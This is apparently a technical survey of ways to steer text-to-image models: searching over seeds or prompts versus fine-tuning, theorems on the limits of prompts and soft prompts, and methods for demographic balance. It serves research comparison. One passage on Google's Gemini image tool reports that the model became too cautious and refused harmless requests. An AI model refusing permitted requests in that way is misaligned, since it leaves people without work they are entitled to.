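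When Clark's group reimplemented DOODL with 20 adjustments per picture, it was about 60 times slower than ordinary sampling, so each adjustment took about as long as sampling three pictures. The original DOODL paper also says the optimisation needs to be faster for some uses. The gradient may not be worth the extra time, since Ma and colleagues found it had no significant advantage over zero-order search on ImageNet.

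### New rewards and repeated costs

The main argument for searching is that a new reward needs no new training run. A designer who switches from wanting small files to wanting pictures without people only has to replace the scoring program. Ramesh and Mardani object that fine-tuning takes a lot of compute and ties a model to one reward, and Kim, Yoon and colleagues similarly object to retraining for each task.

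This objection is a little too strong. Clark's group trained separate LoRA matrices for two preference scores and mixed them in different proportions, which blended the two styles without further training. A developer with a few trained rewards can therefore offer many combinations of them, but each new reward still needs its own training run.

The argument against searching is that it must be repeated for every output. Clark and colleagues raised this objection to optimising the seed, but it also applies to the methods that need less computation. Beyond some number of outputs, training therefore takes less computation than searching, and Bhatnagar has calculated that number for one model. Searching is most attractive for a reward that someone will use only a few times, or for a prompt important enough to justify the wait.

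*Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) also objects that a search over a pool of seeds can do no better than the best seed in the pool. If the model almost never puts the cup to the left of the umbrella, even a perfect verifier will usually reject every image. Training on related prompts can help in such cases, as it did for the dolphin on a bike in DDPO.

A developer can also combine search with training. Guimarães and Perona used a version of Stable Diffusion XL fine-tuned with direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of pictures that people have compared. One picture from this model scored 0.581 on GenEval. Pruning the original model's seeds reached 0.645 with four times the computation, and pruning the fine-tuned model's seeds reached 0.667. The fine-tuned model was a weak comparison for search because its training did not target GenEval's checks. Flow-GRPO, which trained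 a different model on those checks, gained far more without searching afterwards.

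## Can any prompt reach the target?

A prompt search can show that a good prompt exists by finding one, but if the search fails, a better prompt may still exist. Theorists have tried to prove what a prompt can make a fixed model do. Some theorems show that a prompt can have almost unlimited power over the model, while others identify very simple tasks that no prompt can make it solve. Nearly all of these theorems concern transformers, the type of network behind most language models, so applying them to image generators requires care.

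### A prompt as evidence

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, start from how such models learn. During training, a model sees sequences from many different sources, or tasks, and learns to predict the next token, meaning the next word or piece of a word. Nothing labels the task, so the model has to infer it from the tokens so far. The best possible predictor in this situation follows Bayes' rule. It begins with a probability for each task τ that matches how often the task occurs in training, revises these probabilities with every token, and averages the predictions that go with each task:

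P(next token | context) = Σ_τ P(next token | τ, context) · P(τ | context).

A network comes close to this ideal if it is large enough and trained to completion. Under these assumptions, a prompt is evidence about the task. It changes the weights P(τ | context) but not the behaviour for each task.

A suitable prompt then exists whenever the target is a single task that training covered, because a long enough sequence typical of that task will concentrate nearly all the probability on the task. The result does not limit how long the sequence must be.

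Prompting may fail if the target is a mixture of tasks, because the prompt would have to keep several tasks probable in the right proportions, while evidence tends to narrow the probabilities down to one. It may also fail if the target is substantially new, meaning it calls for behaviour unlike that of any training task. Suppose a model was trained only on coins whose flips are independent, and the prompt alternates strictly between heads and tails. A person would spot the pattern, but the ideal predictor would still give heads a probability of about 50%, because none of the training coins alternate. For large language models, it is hard to say what counts as new, since nobody knows exactly which tasks their training data contain.

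### One coin and two coins

The mixture case is easiest to see with coins. For each training sequence, a program draws a coin's probability of heads uniformly between 0 and 1 and flips that coin 100 times. After h heads and t tails, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of

(1 + h) / (2 + h + t).

If the target is a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time, a long prompt works. After 200 heads and 800 tails, the predicted probability of heads is 20.1%, and five more heads in a row raise it only to 20.5%.

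Now let the target be an equal mixture of two coins, one with a 20% chance of heads and the other 80%. The program picks one coin at the start of each sequence and keeps it. The correct probability of heads starts at 50% and changes quickly, since a few flips reveal which coin it is. After one head, there is an 80% chance that it is the 80% coin, so the next flip should be heads with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After five heads in a row, the probability is about 0.80, and further heads barely change it.

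A prefix for this target must contain as many heads as tails for the first prediction to be 50%. The table shows the predicted probability of heads after a run of heads.

| Heads in a row so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target: equal mixture of two coins | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| No prompt | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Prefix of one head and one tail | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
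| Prefix of three heads and three tails | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Without a prompt, the model does well for two flips and then overshoots, reaching 6/7 after five heads. With three heads and three tails in front, it adapts too slowly and reaches only 9/13. A balanced prefix is evidence for a fair coin, so it piles up probability near 50%, exactly where the target has none. The target needs two peaks, at 20% and 80%. Starting from uniform biases, the probabilities have at most one peak after any sequence of flips, so no prefix of heads and tails can work. (A user could switch at random between two prompts, one for each coin, but that is no longer a single prompt.)

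This proof does not cover soft prompts, because learned vectors are not coin flips. Genewein's group therefore tested soft prompts on two small networks, a one-layer transformer and an LSTM (an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time). They trained both on random coins and then adapted them to each target. For the single coin, a soft prompt of six vectors reached the best possible performance, but none of the 64 heads-and-tails prefixes of the same length did, which makes sense because six flips are weak evidence.

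For the mixture, soft prompts of six and 25 vectors improved the predictions but did not reach the optimum. Full fine-tuning reached it on both networks, and LoRA reached it on the transformer, the only network where the group could use it. These experiments show only what gradient descent found in two very small networks, so they do not rule out a soft prompt that reaches the optimum. However, the failure occurred where the theory predicts trouble.

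The result also depends on the training data. If the model had trained on only two coins, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, a balanced prefix would leave the equal mixture intact. If "pick one of two coins and keep it" had been a training task, the mixture would count as a single covered task. Genewein and colleagues also construct a predictor that treats the prompt as a program for computing the desired mixture, so a short prompt can produce any mixture a program can describe. They consider this construction artificial, but a sentence such as "the coin is one of these two" arguably plays a similar role for a language model. The coin experiment is therefore better evidence about prompts made of examples than about prompts made of descriptions.

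### What a prefix does to attention

Another group of results looks inside the transformer. In an attention layer, each position i in the sequence takes a weighted average of vectors vⱼ that the layer computes from all the positions. The weights Aᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1, so the result is tᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what happens when a learned vector goes in front. If it takes a share aᵢ of the attention at position i and contributes the vector v_s, then

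new Aᵢⱼ = (1 − aᵢ) · Aᵢⱼ and new tᵢ = (1 − aᵢ) · tᵢ + aᵢ · v_s.

Suppose a position gives 60% of its attention to one word and 30% to another. If the prefix takes half of the position's attention, the two words get 30% and 15%, so the ratio between them is still two to one. The prefix also shifts the layer's output towards v_s, a direction that does not depend on the rest of the input. Fine-tuning can change the ratio because it can change the matrices that determine the attention weights.

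In one experiment, a small transformer with one attention head was trained to sort numbers in ascending order, and it attended to the smallest numbers first. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order by shifting its attention to the largest. Prefix-tuning is a stronger method than a soft prompt and inserts learned vectors at every layer. With prefix-tuning, the model still attended to the zeros, the smallest numbers, and its output was not sorted in either order.

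The equations assume a fixed input to the layer, but in a deep network the pull towards v_s changes the next layer's input, so attention there can shift. In the first version of their paper, Petrov and colleagues concluded that prompts and prefixes "cannot learn novel tasks that require new attention patterns". Genewein's group quotes a later version with "may not be able to", which fits the proof better. Petrov and colleagues also found that a prefix can combine skills learned in training to solve some new tasks that resemble the old ones.

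### Two examples that no soft prompt can fit

In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) construct a task with two examples for a given one-layer transformer and use the same property of attention to prove that no soft prompt, however long, can fit it.

Both inputs consist of two tokens and end in the same one: (x₁, x₀) and (x₂, x₀). The task requires different outputs at x₀. After the attention layer, a small feedforward network processes each position separately. If this network is invertible, the required outputs determine the vectors b₁ and b₂ that attention must deliver at x₀. Let a₁ and a₂ be the vectors it delivers without a prompt, and p the average that x₀ takes over the prompt. Because x₀ and the prompt are the same in both examples, p is the same too. A successful prompt would have to satisfy

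b₁ = λ₁a₁ + (1 − λ₁)p and b₂ = λ₂a₂ + (1 − λ₂)p,

where λ₁ and λ₂ lie strictly between 0 and 1. Wang's group chooses the examples so that a₁ is at right angles to a₂, b₁ and b₂. Taking the dot product of each equation with a₁ then gives

0 = λ₁‖a₁‖² + (1 − λ₁)(p · a₁) and 0 = (1 − λ₂)(p · a₁).

The equation on the right implies that p · a₁ is zero, but the one on the left implies that it is negative, so no p can satisfy both. A longer prompt doesn't help because it only changes p and the λs.

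The researchers also built three such tasks and trained on them. Extending the soft prompt beyond a certain length did not reduce the error. LoRA and fine-tuning the feedforward network each fitted both examples almost perfectly.

The proof assumes that the attention matrices have full rank, which is unrealistic for models with several attention heads. In BERT-Base, an older language model, for example, each head works with 64 dimensions out of 768. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) removes this assumption. Its proof allows several heads, provided the vectors have enough dimensions, and also rules out approximate solutions. It still requires a single layer, a shared token and small weights in the feedforward network.

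The single-layer assumption matters most because, in a deeper network, the vector at x₀ already contains information about x₁ or x₂ after the first layer, so the prompt's contribution can differ between the examples from then on. Wang's group proved a theorem for deeper networks, but it applies only while the prompt's vectors stay below a certain size. When they trained a soft prompt for LLaMA 7B, an open language model, the vectors kept growing until the error stopped falling.

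The paper also compares how many parameters each method has to learn. To memorise n examples, a soft prompt may need at least n vectors of d numbers each, or nd parameters. LoRA can do it with a number of parameters proportional to nd. The two quantities grow at the same rate, so the theorem does not establish a gap between the methods, although it is sometimes read as favouring LoRA.

### How much a prompt can hold

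Meyer and colleagues also ask how many arbitrary question-and-answer pairs a prompt can make a model memorise. To answer this, they compare the number of prompts with the number of possible answers. Almost identical prompts have almost identical effects, so only a limited number of prompts have distinguishable effects.

Suppose the prompt has m_p vectors of d numbers each, no vector is longer than r, and an error of ε is acceptable. Let L be the largest factor by which the model can magnify a change in its input. There are then at most (3Lr/ε)^(d·m_p) prompts with distinguishable effects. For k answers of m vectors each, there are at least (r/3ε)^(d·m·k) distinguishable sets of answers. Once

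k · m > m_p · log(3Lr/ε) / log(r/3ε),

there are more sets of answers than prompts, and the share that any prompt can produce shrinks exponentially with k. If L is 1,000 and ε is a thirtieth of r, the ratio of the logarithms is about 5. A prompt of 100 vectors can then dictate only about 500 vectors of arbitrary answers. Doubling the prompt at best doubles this number.

A second theorem shows that memory has a limit, however long the prompt. Attention takes averages, so the effect of a very long prompt depends roughly on the proportions in which different vectors occur. If the vectors cannot exceed a fixed size, only a finite number of these mixtures have distinguishable effects. The paper presents this as an explanation of why language models do worse with very long inputs. That seems too strong, because the theorem doesn't show that any current model is near the limit. The proof gives only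 an upper bound on the limit, and that bound is larger than (2Lr)^d, which is more than 10²³¹ pairs with Lr = 1 and 768 dimensions.

Written prompts are further limited because there are only finitely many of a given length. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that prompts much shorter than the answer cannot produce every possible long answer. With a vocabulary of T tokens, for example, there are T¹⁰ prompts of ten tokens but T²⁰ answers of twenty. When a prompt is extremely long, the question receives so little attention that the model gives nearly the same answer to any two questions with the same length and last token. Prompts whose length is proportional to that of the answer can avoid both problems, at least in some transformers.

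Yu's group also proved that deciding whether a suitable written prompt of limited length exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer, which means no known method solves every such problem quickly. The proof builds a transformer that encodes a logic puzzle, so that finding the prompt means solving the puzzle. Prompts for trained models may be much easier to find, and automated searches often find better ones. But the theorem is a reason not to treat a failed search as proof that no prompt would work.

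### Transformers that a prompt can program

The universality theorems seem to contradict all this. In the same paper as their impossibility proof, Wang and colleagues show that some transformer can imitate any function in a very large class when given the right soft prompt. These functions turn one sequence of vectors into another and are Lipschitz with a chosen constant, meaning the output changes by at most that constant times the change in the input.

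The construction rounds every input and output to a grid, which leaves a finite number of functions, and gives each function a number. The prompt supplies the number, and the transformer looks up the function and applies it. The number of functions quickly becomes enormous. If the input and output each consist of two numbers, each rounded to one of ten values, there are 100 possible inputs and 100 possible outputs, and therefore 100¹⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ functions.

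Petrov and colleagues give a smaller example. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 27 ways to assign one output token to each input token. A one-token written prompt can select at most three of these assignments. Petrov and colleagues build a transformer in which a single learned vector can select any of the 27, because the vector's coordinates specify the output token for each input token.

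Later papers reduce the size of the network. According to *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a transformer with one attention head is enough if its depth grows in proportion to sequence length. The construction in *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) needs only eight layers and a short prompt, but it replaces a standard component of the network with a specially designed function.

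Such constructions can also require impractically long prompts. Meyer's group calculated the prompt length for a theorem by Hu and colleagues, using vectors the size of BERT-Base's. To memorise two pairs of two-token sequences, the prompt would need more than 10^(10^640) numbers.

In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) use a single attention layer with random, untrained weights instead of a specially designed model. They show that, with probability 1, some soft prompt makes the layer approximate a given function f as closely as desired. The function assigns a number to each input x, which is a single vector from a bounded, smooth surface. It must be Hölder continuous, a somewhat weaker condition than Lipschitz continuity.

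Their prompt stores examples of the function. Each of its n vectors encodes one point xᵢ and the value yᵢ = f(xᵢ). The vectors are solutions to linear equations that make the attention on example i proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²), where h sets how quickly attention falls off with distance. The output is then close to the weighted average

Σᵢ yᵢ · exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²) / Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²),

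a standard way to estimate a function from examples. The equations also include a constant that raises the attention on all the examples, so that the attention x pays to itself becomes negligible. They have a solution whenever a certain matrix of weights has full rank, which is almost always true of random weights.

Improving accuracy takes many more prompt vectors if the surface has many dimensions. For a Lipschitz function on a surface with D dimensions, the average squared error falls roughly as n^(−2/(2 + D)), where n is the number of prompt vectors. Halving the error takes about three times as many vectors if D is 1 and about 64 times as many if D is 10. The vectors also have to grow longer as n increases.

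Some experimental evidence supports prompting an untrained network. Genewein's group trained soft prompts for a transformer with random weights, and the prompted network predicted flips of random coins almost as well as the ideal predictor. Its predictions quickly got worse on sequences longer than the 50 flips in the tuning data, and soft prompts hardly affected an untrained LSTM.

### Why the theorems do not conflict

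Most universality theorems start with a set of functions and construct a transformer that a prompt can steer to any of them, whereas the impossibility theorems start with a transformer and look for a task that no prompt can make it perform. Some transformers can therefore be very responsive to prompts even though others cannot be prompted to do certain tasks. Petrov's group points out that the network in its own construction reads an entry from a table in the prompt. The network never needs a new attention pattern over the input, so the limit on attention does not restrict it. There is no reason to expect a model trained on ordinary text to work this way.

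Hsu and Lai's theorem comes closer to contradicting the impossibility result, because it covers almost every random one-layer network and Wang's group proved the impossibility for one layer. But the two results concern different inputs. In the impossible task, both inputs end in the same token, so the prompt contributes the same vector p to both. In Hsu and Lai's theorem, each input is a single token, so two different inputs direct different amounts of attention to each example in the prompt, and the prompt can contribute a different vector to each. A single-token input also has no division of attention among its own tokens for a prompt to change.

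The theorem is also consistent with the ceiling on memory, which holds for a fixed error and a fixed limit on the size of the vectors, because Hsu and Lai allow longer prompts and larger vectors as the error shrinks. The catalogue construction avoids the ceiling by using a different and larger transformer for a smaller error.

### From transformers to image generators

In these theorems, the prompt and the input form one sequence, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 keeps them separate. Its image network receives the text encoder's vectors through cross-attention, where each image position distributes its attention over the words. Petrov's equations also apply to a single cross-attention layer. If learned vectors are appended to the user's words after the encoder, each image position divides its remaining attention among those words in the same proportions as before. Rewording the prompt can change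 these proportions because it changes the words' own vectors. A vector inserted before the encoder, as in textual inversion, can also change how the encoder represents the other words.

The limit applies only to one layer at one sampling step, even for vectors added after the encoder. Changes in that layer alter the input to later layers, and the sampler feeds the result back into the network dozens of times. We can therefore conclude little about the finished picture from a proof about one layer. Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX process text and image vectors in a joint sequence, which is closer to the setting of the theorems, but they also have many layers and steps.

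Hsu and Lai remark that cross-attention would make their construction exact, because the input could no longer attend to itself. This suggests that the separate encoder alone is not an obstacle to soft prompts. But their result covers only the output of one attention layer, and a generator passes that output through a large trained network.

The Bayesian account transfers more readily, with one change. The coin model's prompt consists of earlier flips, whereas an image generator's prompt is a description. An ideal generator that has trained on captioned pictures would follow

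p(x | c) ∝ p(c | x) · p(x),

where p(c | x) is the probability that picture x has caption c. Suppose "plain background" appears in the captions of 4% of pictures with small files and 1% of pictures with large ones. Adding the phrase then makes small files four times as likely relative to large ones, even though no caption mentions file size. If "40 kilobytes" is equally rare in the captions of all pictures, adding it changes nothing. An ideal generator therefore cannot use text to separate pictures that captions never distinguish, which supports the argument of Black and colleagues about exact file sizes.

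A description can also be broad enough to cover many kinds of picture, as "an animal" does, so the coin model's trouble with mixtures may not arise in the same form. Real generators also fall short of the ideal, as Zhang and Liu's test with the cup and the umbrella showed. The theory's positive condition assumes a fully trained model, so it guarantees nothing in such cases.

The impossibility and memory theorems also concern producing particular outputs, exactly or nearly so, which is more than a reward usually requires. Stable Diffusion 1.4 accepts up to 75 tokens from a vocabulary of about 49,000, which allows roughly 10³⁵² prompts. There are about 10^1,900,000 possible pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, so for a given seed, almost none of them has a prompt that produces it. But nearly all of those pictures look like random noise, and a high reward seldom depends on producing one specific picture.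 A vast number of pictures would have a small file size, a high aesthetic score or a cup on the correct side. A prompt only has to make the generator reliably produce some of the pictures that meet the goal, and these theorems do not establish whether a trained generator has such a prompt. For a particular generator and reward, finding one would settle the question, but a failed search would not.

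## Can a prompt express a goal about many outputs at once?

No single picture can meet or fail a goal such as showing women in half of all pictures of doctors, so the goal is difficult to express through a reward as well as through a prompt.

### Scoring a set of pictures

Averaging a reward computed on each picture separately never makes an even split of women and men the only best mix. The average is linear in q, the share of women, so it is highest when the pictures show all women or all men, or it is the same for every mix.

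A KL penalty can get around this. In the exact solution, a bonus of b for pictures of women multiplies the odds of a woman by exp(b/β). If the original model draws women in 10% of its pictures of doctors, a bonus of β · log 9, or about 2.2β, raises the share to exactly 50%. But pictures of nurses and mechanics need different bonuses, and a developer can find the right ones only by counting the women in a batch of pictures for each occupation.

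Scoring the batch directly is simpler. In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) score a set of k pictures by how many of the wanted groups appear in it. A group that makes up a share q_d of the model's outputs appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q_d)^k, and the average score is the sum of these probabilities. For two groups and two pictures, the average is 1 + 2q(1 − q), where q is one group's share. This is 1.18 at a 90:10 split and peaks at 1.5 when the split is even. They prove that an even split is the only maximum for any k above 1, and that every mix has the same average score when k = 1.

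### From the batch to the single picture

Training still has to change individual pictures, so the method must divide the batch's score among them. The simplest way is to give every picture the same score. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, generated 16 pictures per prompt and used a classifier to sort them into four skin-tone categories. With s_a for the share of category a, the reward for the whole batch was

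−√( Σₐ (s_a − ¼)² ).

The reward is zero when a batch of 16 pictures has four in each skin-tone category, and −0.87 when all 16 are in one category. A picture with a rare skin tone gets the same reward as the others in its batch, so the model learns only from differences between batches.

The method reduced the skew of Stable Diffusion 2 on portraits of 100 occupations from 0.556 to 0.453, measured by the same formula without the minus sign. If the three less common categories were equal in size, the most common category would have fallen from 73% to 64% of pictures. Training on ImageReward alone raised the average skew from 0.567 to 0.659, while training on skin tone, ImageReward and object composition together reduced it to 0.499.

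*HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents Fair-GRPO, a method that gives each picture its own reward. If a batch of N pictures includes N_k from a group, the reward for each picture of that group is roughly log((N − N_k)/N_k). In a batch with 12 pictures of men and 4 of women, each picture of a woman gets 1.1 and each picture of a man gets −1.1. With eight of each, every picture gets zero. This works like the bonus described above, except that the program recalculates it for every batch.

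Shen and colleagues instead give each picture a target. Their program generates 24 pictures for an occupation, and a classifier estimates how likely each is to show a woman. The program then draws random sets of 24 labels, half of them "woman" on average, and matches each set to the pictures in the way that requires the least total change. It keeps a picture's label only if the picture receives it in at least 80% of the draws. As a result, the ten most female-looking pictures are labelled "woman", the ten most male-looking are labelled "man", and the four in between get no label. If three of the 24 pictures show women, training pushes seven of the pictures of men towards looking like women.

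The gradient runs from the classifier back through the sampler, much as in DRaFT. In a test with the full gradient, the loss did not fall in 1,000 updates, so Shen's group dropped the products of derivatives that link one sampling step to another and gave every step equal weight. Other terms in the loss keep each picture similar to the one the original model makes from the same seed.

They measured the gap between the shares of men and women for each of 50 occupations that were not in the training set. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average gap fell from 0.67 to 0.23. The more common gender's share fell from about five in six pictures to about three in five. With 60 pictures per occupation, even a perfectly balanced model would show a gap of about 0.10 by chance. The method can also target an uneven split. With a target of 25% older people, it reached 24.8% on average.

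Balancing one attribute did not balance the other. Training on gender alone left the racial gap at 0.44, close to the original 0.42, and training on race alone left the gender gap at 0.74. Training on both reduced the racial gap to 0.09 and the gender gap to 0.16.

### What one fixed prompt can do

Written instructions did much less in the same experiments. Adding a phrase such as "if all individuals can be a lawyer irrespective of their gender" reduced the gender gap only to 0.56. This is partly because occupations start with different shares of women. A phrase that triples the odds of a woman in every occupation would balance one that starts at 25% women but push one that is already balanced to 75%.

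A learned prompt came much closer. Shen's group trained only five vectors at the start of the prompt, with the same batch-level loss, and the gap fell to 0.24. The gap was 0.23 with LoRA on the text encoder and 0.17 with LoRA on both the text encoder and the image network. The text encoder processes the five vectors together with the occupation, so their effect can differ between lawyers and nurses. So one fixed prompt can produce a fairly even mix, at least if it doesn't have to be made of words. Most of the improvement seems to come from scoring the batch, whether training changes the weights or the prompt.

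### Choosing among prompts at random

An ordinary written prompt can also work if a program varies it. Before each picture, the program flips a coin and asks for either "a female doctor" or "a male doctor". The pictures then follow the distribution

p(x) = ½ · p(x | "a female doctor") + ½ · p(x | "a male doctor").

If the generator follows the added words, women appear in about half the pictures. A weighted coin gives other shares. The program can also alternate between the two prompts to get exactly five women in every ten pictures. A trained model that draws each picture independently, even with equal odds, would produce exactly five in ten only about a quarter of the time.

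The same method avoids the limit that Genewein and colleagues found for an equal mixture of two coins, provided the task is to generate sequences. Before each new sequence, a program can choose at random between a long prompt typical of the 20% coin and one typical of the 80% coin. With long enough prompts, the sequences follow the target mixture as closely as desired.

Choosing a prompt at random doesn't help predict a sequence that has already begun. After five heads, the next flip should be heads with a probability of about 80%, but a program that picks its prompt at random will predict 20% half the time. The program could run both prompts and weight them by how well each had predicted the flips so far, but then it would be doing the inference that the prompted model fails to do. This limitation hardly matters for pictures of doctors, since users want new pictures and not predictions about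 old ones.

Fair Diffusion (Friedrich et al., 2023), an early method, randomly adds cues such as "male" or "female" when it detects an occupation on its list. Shen's group points out that this fails for occupations missing from the list, though a language model could probably recognise most of the missing occupations now.

Words added to a prompt also have their own associations. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) found that naming one attribute in a prompt made the others more skewed. For example, requests for "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair. A program can counter this by sampling gender, race and age together, though this makes the prompts longer.

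*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested methods on pictures of several people. *Embedding Arithmetic*, which adds a demographic direction to the prompt's vectors, achieved the best overall racial balance, but it did so by making the people within each picture more alike than in the original model's pictures. A program that adds a single word to "three doctors" would probably also make the people in each picture more alike, so it should describe each person separately.

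Few studies have measured the effect of random attribute words on current models. In *FairFlow*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) steered a few layers inside FLUX.1-dev and got more diverse pictures than with Fair Diffusion. Neither method changes the weights, so the comparison provides little evidence about training. Results also differ greatly between prompt methods. In *KG-FairDiff* (2026), refining prompts with a knowledge graph lowered a measure of racial bias in Stable Diffusion by 0.140, while optimising prompts for unusual pictures lowered it by only 0.004.

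### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, Google switched off the Gemini app's ability to generate pictures of people, about three weeks after launching it. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported criticism of how the app showed the race of historical figures. A day later, Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people for requests such as football players, but that this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

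Raghavan, a senior vice president, does not explain whether "tuning" meant changing the model's weights or rewriting users' prompts, so the episode is not evidence against one approach over the other. A program that adds random words to every prompt would make the same mistake when asked for a medieval king, and a model trained to produce an even mix on every prompt could too. Onoda's group acknowledges that its even target does not suit prompts whose context implies a particular group.

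Park's group tried to handle such differences with FairPro. For each request, a language model writes new instructions for interpreting the prompt, which keep the attributes the user stated and encourage variety in the others. FairPro reduced demographic skew in several recent generators, and the GenEval score of one of them, Qwen-Image, fell only from 0.877 to 0.874. The method depends on the language model detecting when the setting, rather than an explicit word, rules out variety.

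### Comparisons on current models

Onoda and colleagues made the most direct comparison between changing the prompt and training the model. They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to generate 16 pictures for each of 200 occupations that were not in the training set. A separate classifier sorted the faces into five racial categories. The balance score is 1 when all five are equally common, and the last column is a CLIP measure of how well the pictures match their prompts.

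| Method | What it changes | Balance | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Nothing | 0.494 | 0.222 |
| FairImagen | The prompt's vectors | 0.516 | 0.152 |
| Weak Guidance | Guidance during sampling | 0.738 | 0.156 |
| GRPO, pictures scored singly | The weights | 0.521 | 0.218 |
| GRPO, group counts as in Fair-GRPO | The weights | 0.561 | 0.222 |
| MultiMaxPO | The weights | 0.771 | 0.225 |

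In its simplest form, MultiMaxPO, the group's own method, gives a picture credit for a category only if it fits that category better than every other picture in the set. The credit equals the margin over the next-best picture, so a second clear example of a category adds little. The other two trained models did worse than Weak Guidance, so changing the weights is not enough without a good rule for dividing the credit. On FLUX.1-dev, MultiMaxPO improved the balance score less, from 0.387 to 0.581.

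The balance score pools all occupations, which makes every method look more balanced than it is. A model that drew only men as mechanics and only women as nurses could get a perfect score for gender. Within the 16 pictures for a single occupation, all five racial categories appeared in just 19% of batches after training with MultiMaxPO, up from 9%. If a generator chose each category with equal probability, the figure would be 86%. A program that cycled through five attribute words in the prompts would cover all five categories in every batch, provided the generator followed the prompts. Onoda's group, Shen's group and the *HoloFair* experiments did not test such a program.

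*HoloFair* also shows that balance can depend heavily on a prompt's wording. Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.82 out of 1 for variety of gender, age and race with neutral prompts, but 0.29 on the hardest prompts that added words such as "professional" or "aggressive". On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Fair-GRPO raised an index that combines results from both kinds of prompt from 0.521 to 0.677, while fine-tuning on a dataset of labelled faces raised it to 0.619.

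### What each approach needs

Someone has to name the groups and choose their shares, whether the method changes prompts or weights. Training on a batch reward also needs a classifier, and the model can learn the classifier's mistakes. Shen's group merged eight racial categories into four because classifiers could not reliably tell some of them apart. Training the image network sometimes produced faces on which the classifier and human viewers disagreed about gender. The group's method also treats gender as binary.

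Adding random attribute words to prompts requires a classifier only to check the results. The words can name any group the generator can draw, though it may draw some groups as stereotypes. A trained model keeps its new balance wherever people run it, while a prompt program works only if it edits prompts before they reach the model. Neither approach is likely to help with a group the generator never draws. MultiMaxPO, for example, can only reinforce categories that already appear in its samples.

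A decisive test would run both approaches on the same current generator with the same target shares. One approach would draw gender, race and age words together at random and add them to the prompt, and the other would train the generator with MultiMaxPO or the loss from Shen's group. The prompts should include unfamiliar occupations, loaded adjectives, groups of people, and historical or explicit requests that call for no change. The test should measure shares separately for each prompt, variety within each picture, image quality and unwanted changes, with human raters checking the classifier. If adding random words works as well as training on all of these measures, demographic balance is no longer an example of a goal that requires changing the weights.

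## Does training add anything the original model could not produce?

A policy gradient reinforces pictures that the model has already made, so training might only make rare successes more common. In that case, a user who kept sampling from the original model would eventually find the same pictures. DDPO's pictures of dolphins on bicycles suggest that training can do more, because the original model never produced a correct one.

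Strictly speaking, training almost never adds anything the original model could not produce, because, as Bhatnagar points out, an image generator gives every picture some probability, however small. In practice, the number of tries a user would need matters. Zhang and Liu measured this, one skill at a time, for the public version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that Liu and colleagues had trained with Flow-GRPO.

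### Sharpening and unlocking

The test used 553 GenEval prompts, none of which appear in the training data. Both models generated 32 images per prompt from the same 32 seeds, with a deterministic sampler. An image counted as correct only if GenEval's detector found exactly the requested objects. GenEval's own rule usually ignores extra objects, so the scores here are lower than the published ones. The original model scores 51% instead of 64%, and the trained model scores 91% instead of 94%.

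The main measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k images is correct. If m of n images are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k images from n. With 4 correct images out of 32, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@8 is 70%.

*Sharpening* means that the trained model more often succeeds at what the original model already drew sometimes. *Unlocking* means that it solves prompts the original model did not. To tell them apart, Zhang and Liu find the smallest k at which the original model's pass@k matches the trained model's pass@1. They call a skill sharpened if 32 images or fewer are enough and pass@32 rises by at most two points, unlocked if 32 images are not enough, and mixed otherwise.

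| Skill | Original, pass@1 | Original, pass@32 | Trained, pass@1 | Trained, pass@32 | Original images needed to match one trained image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 4 |
| Two objects | 50% | 99% | 95% | 99% | 10 |
| Counting | 55% | 99% | 94% | 100% | 8 |
| Colours | 71% | 96% | 89% | 97% | 5 |
| Spatial relations | 16% | 69% | 94% | 100% | more than 128 |
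| Two objects with a colour each | 37% | 90% | 79% | 98% | 8 |

Training made the model more reliable at the first four skills, but the original model had already solved 347 of their 353 prompts within 32 tries, so there was almost nothing new for training to add. Averaged over the whole benchmark, one image from the trained model does as well as 31 from the original, but that figure does not match any one of the six skills.

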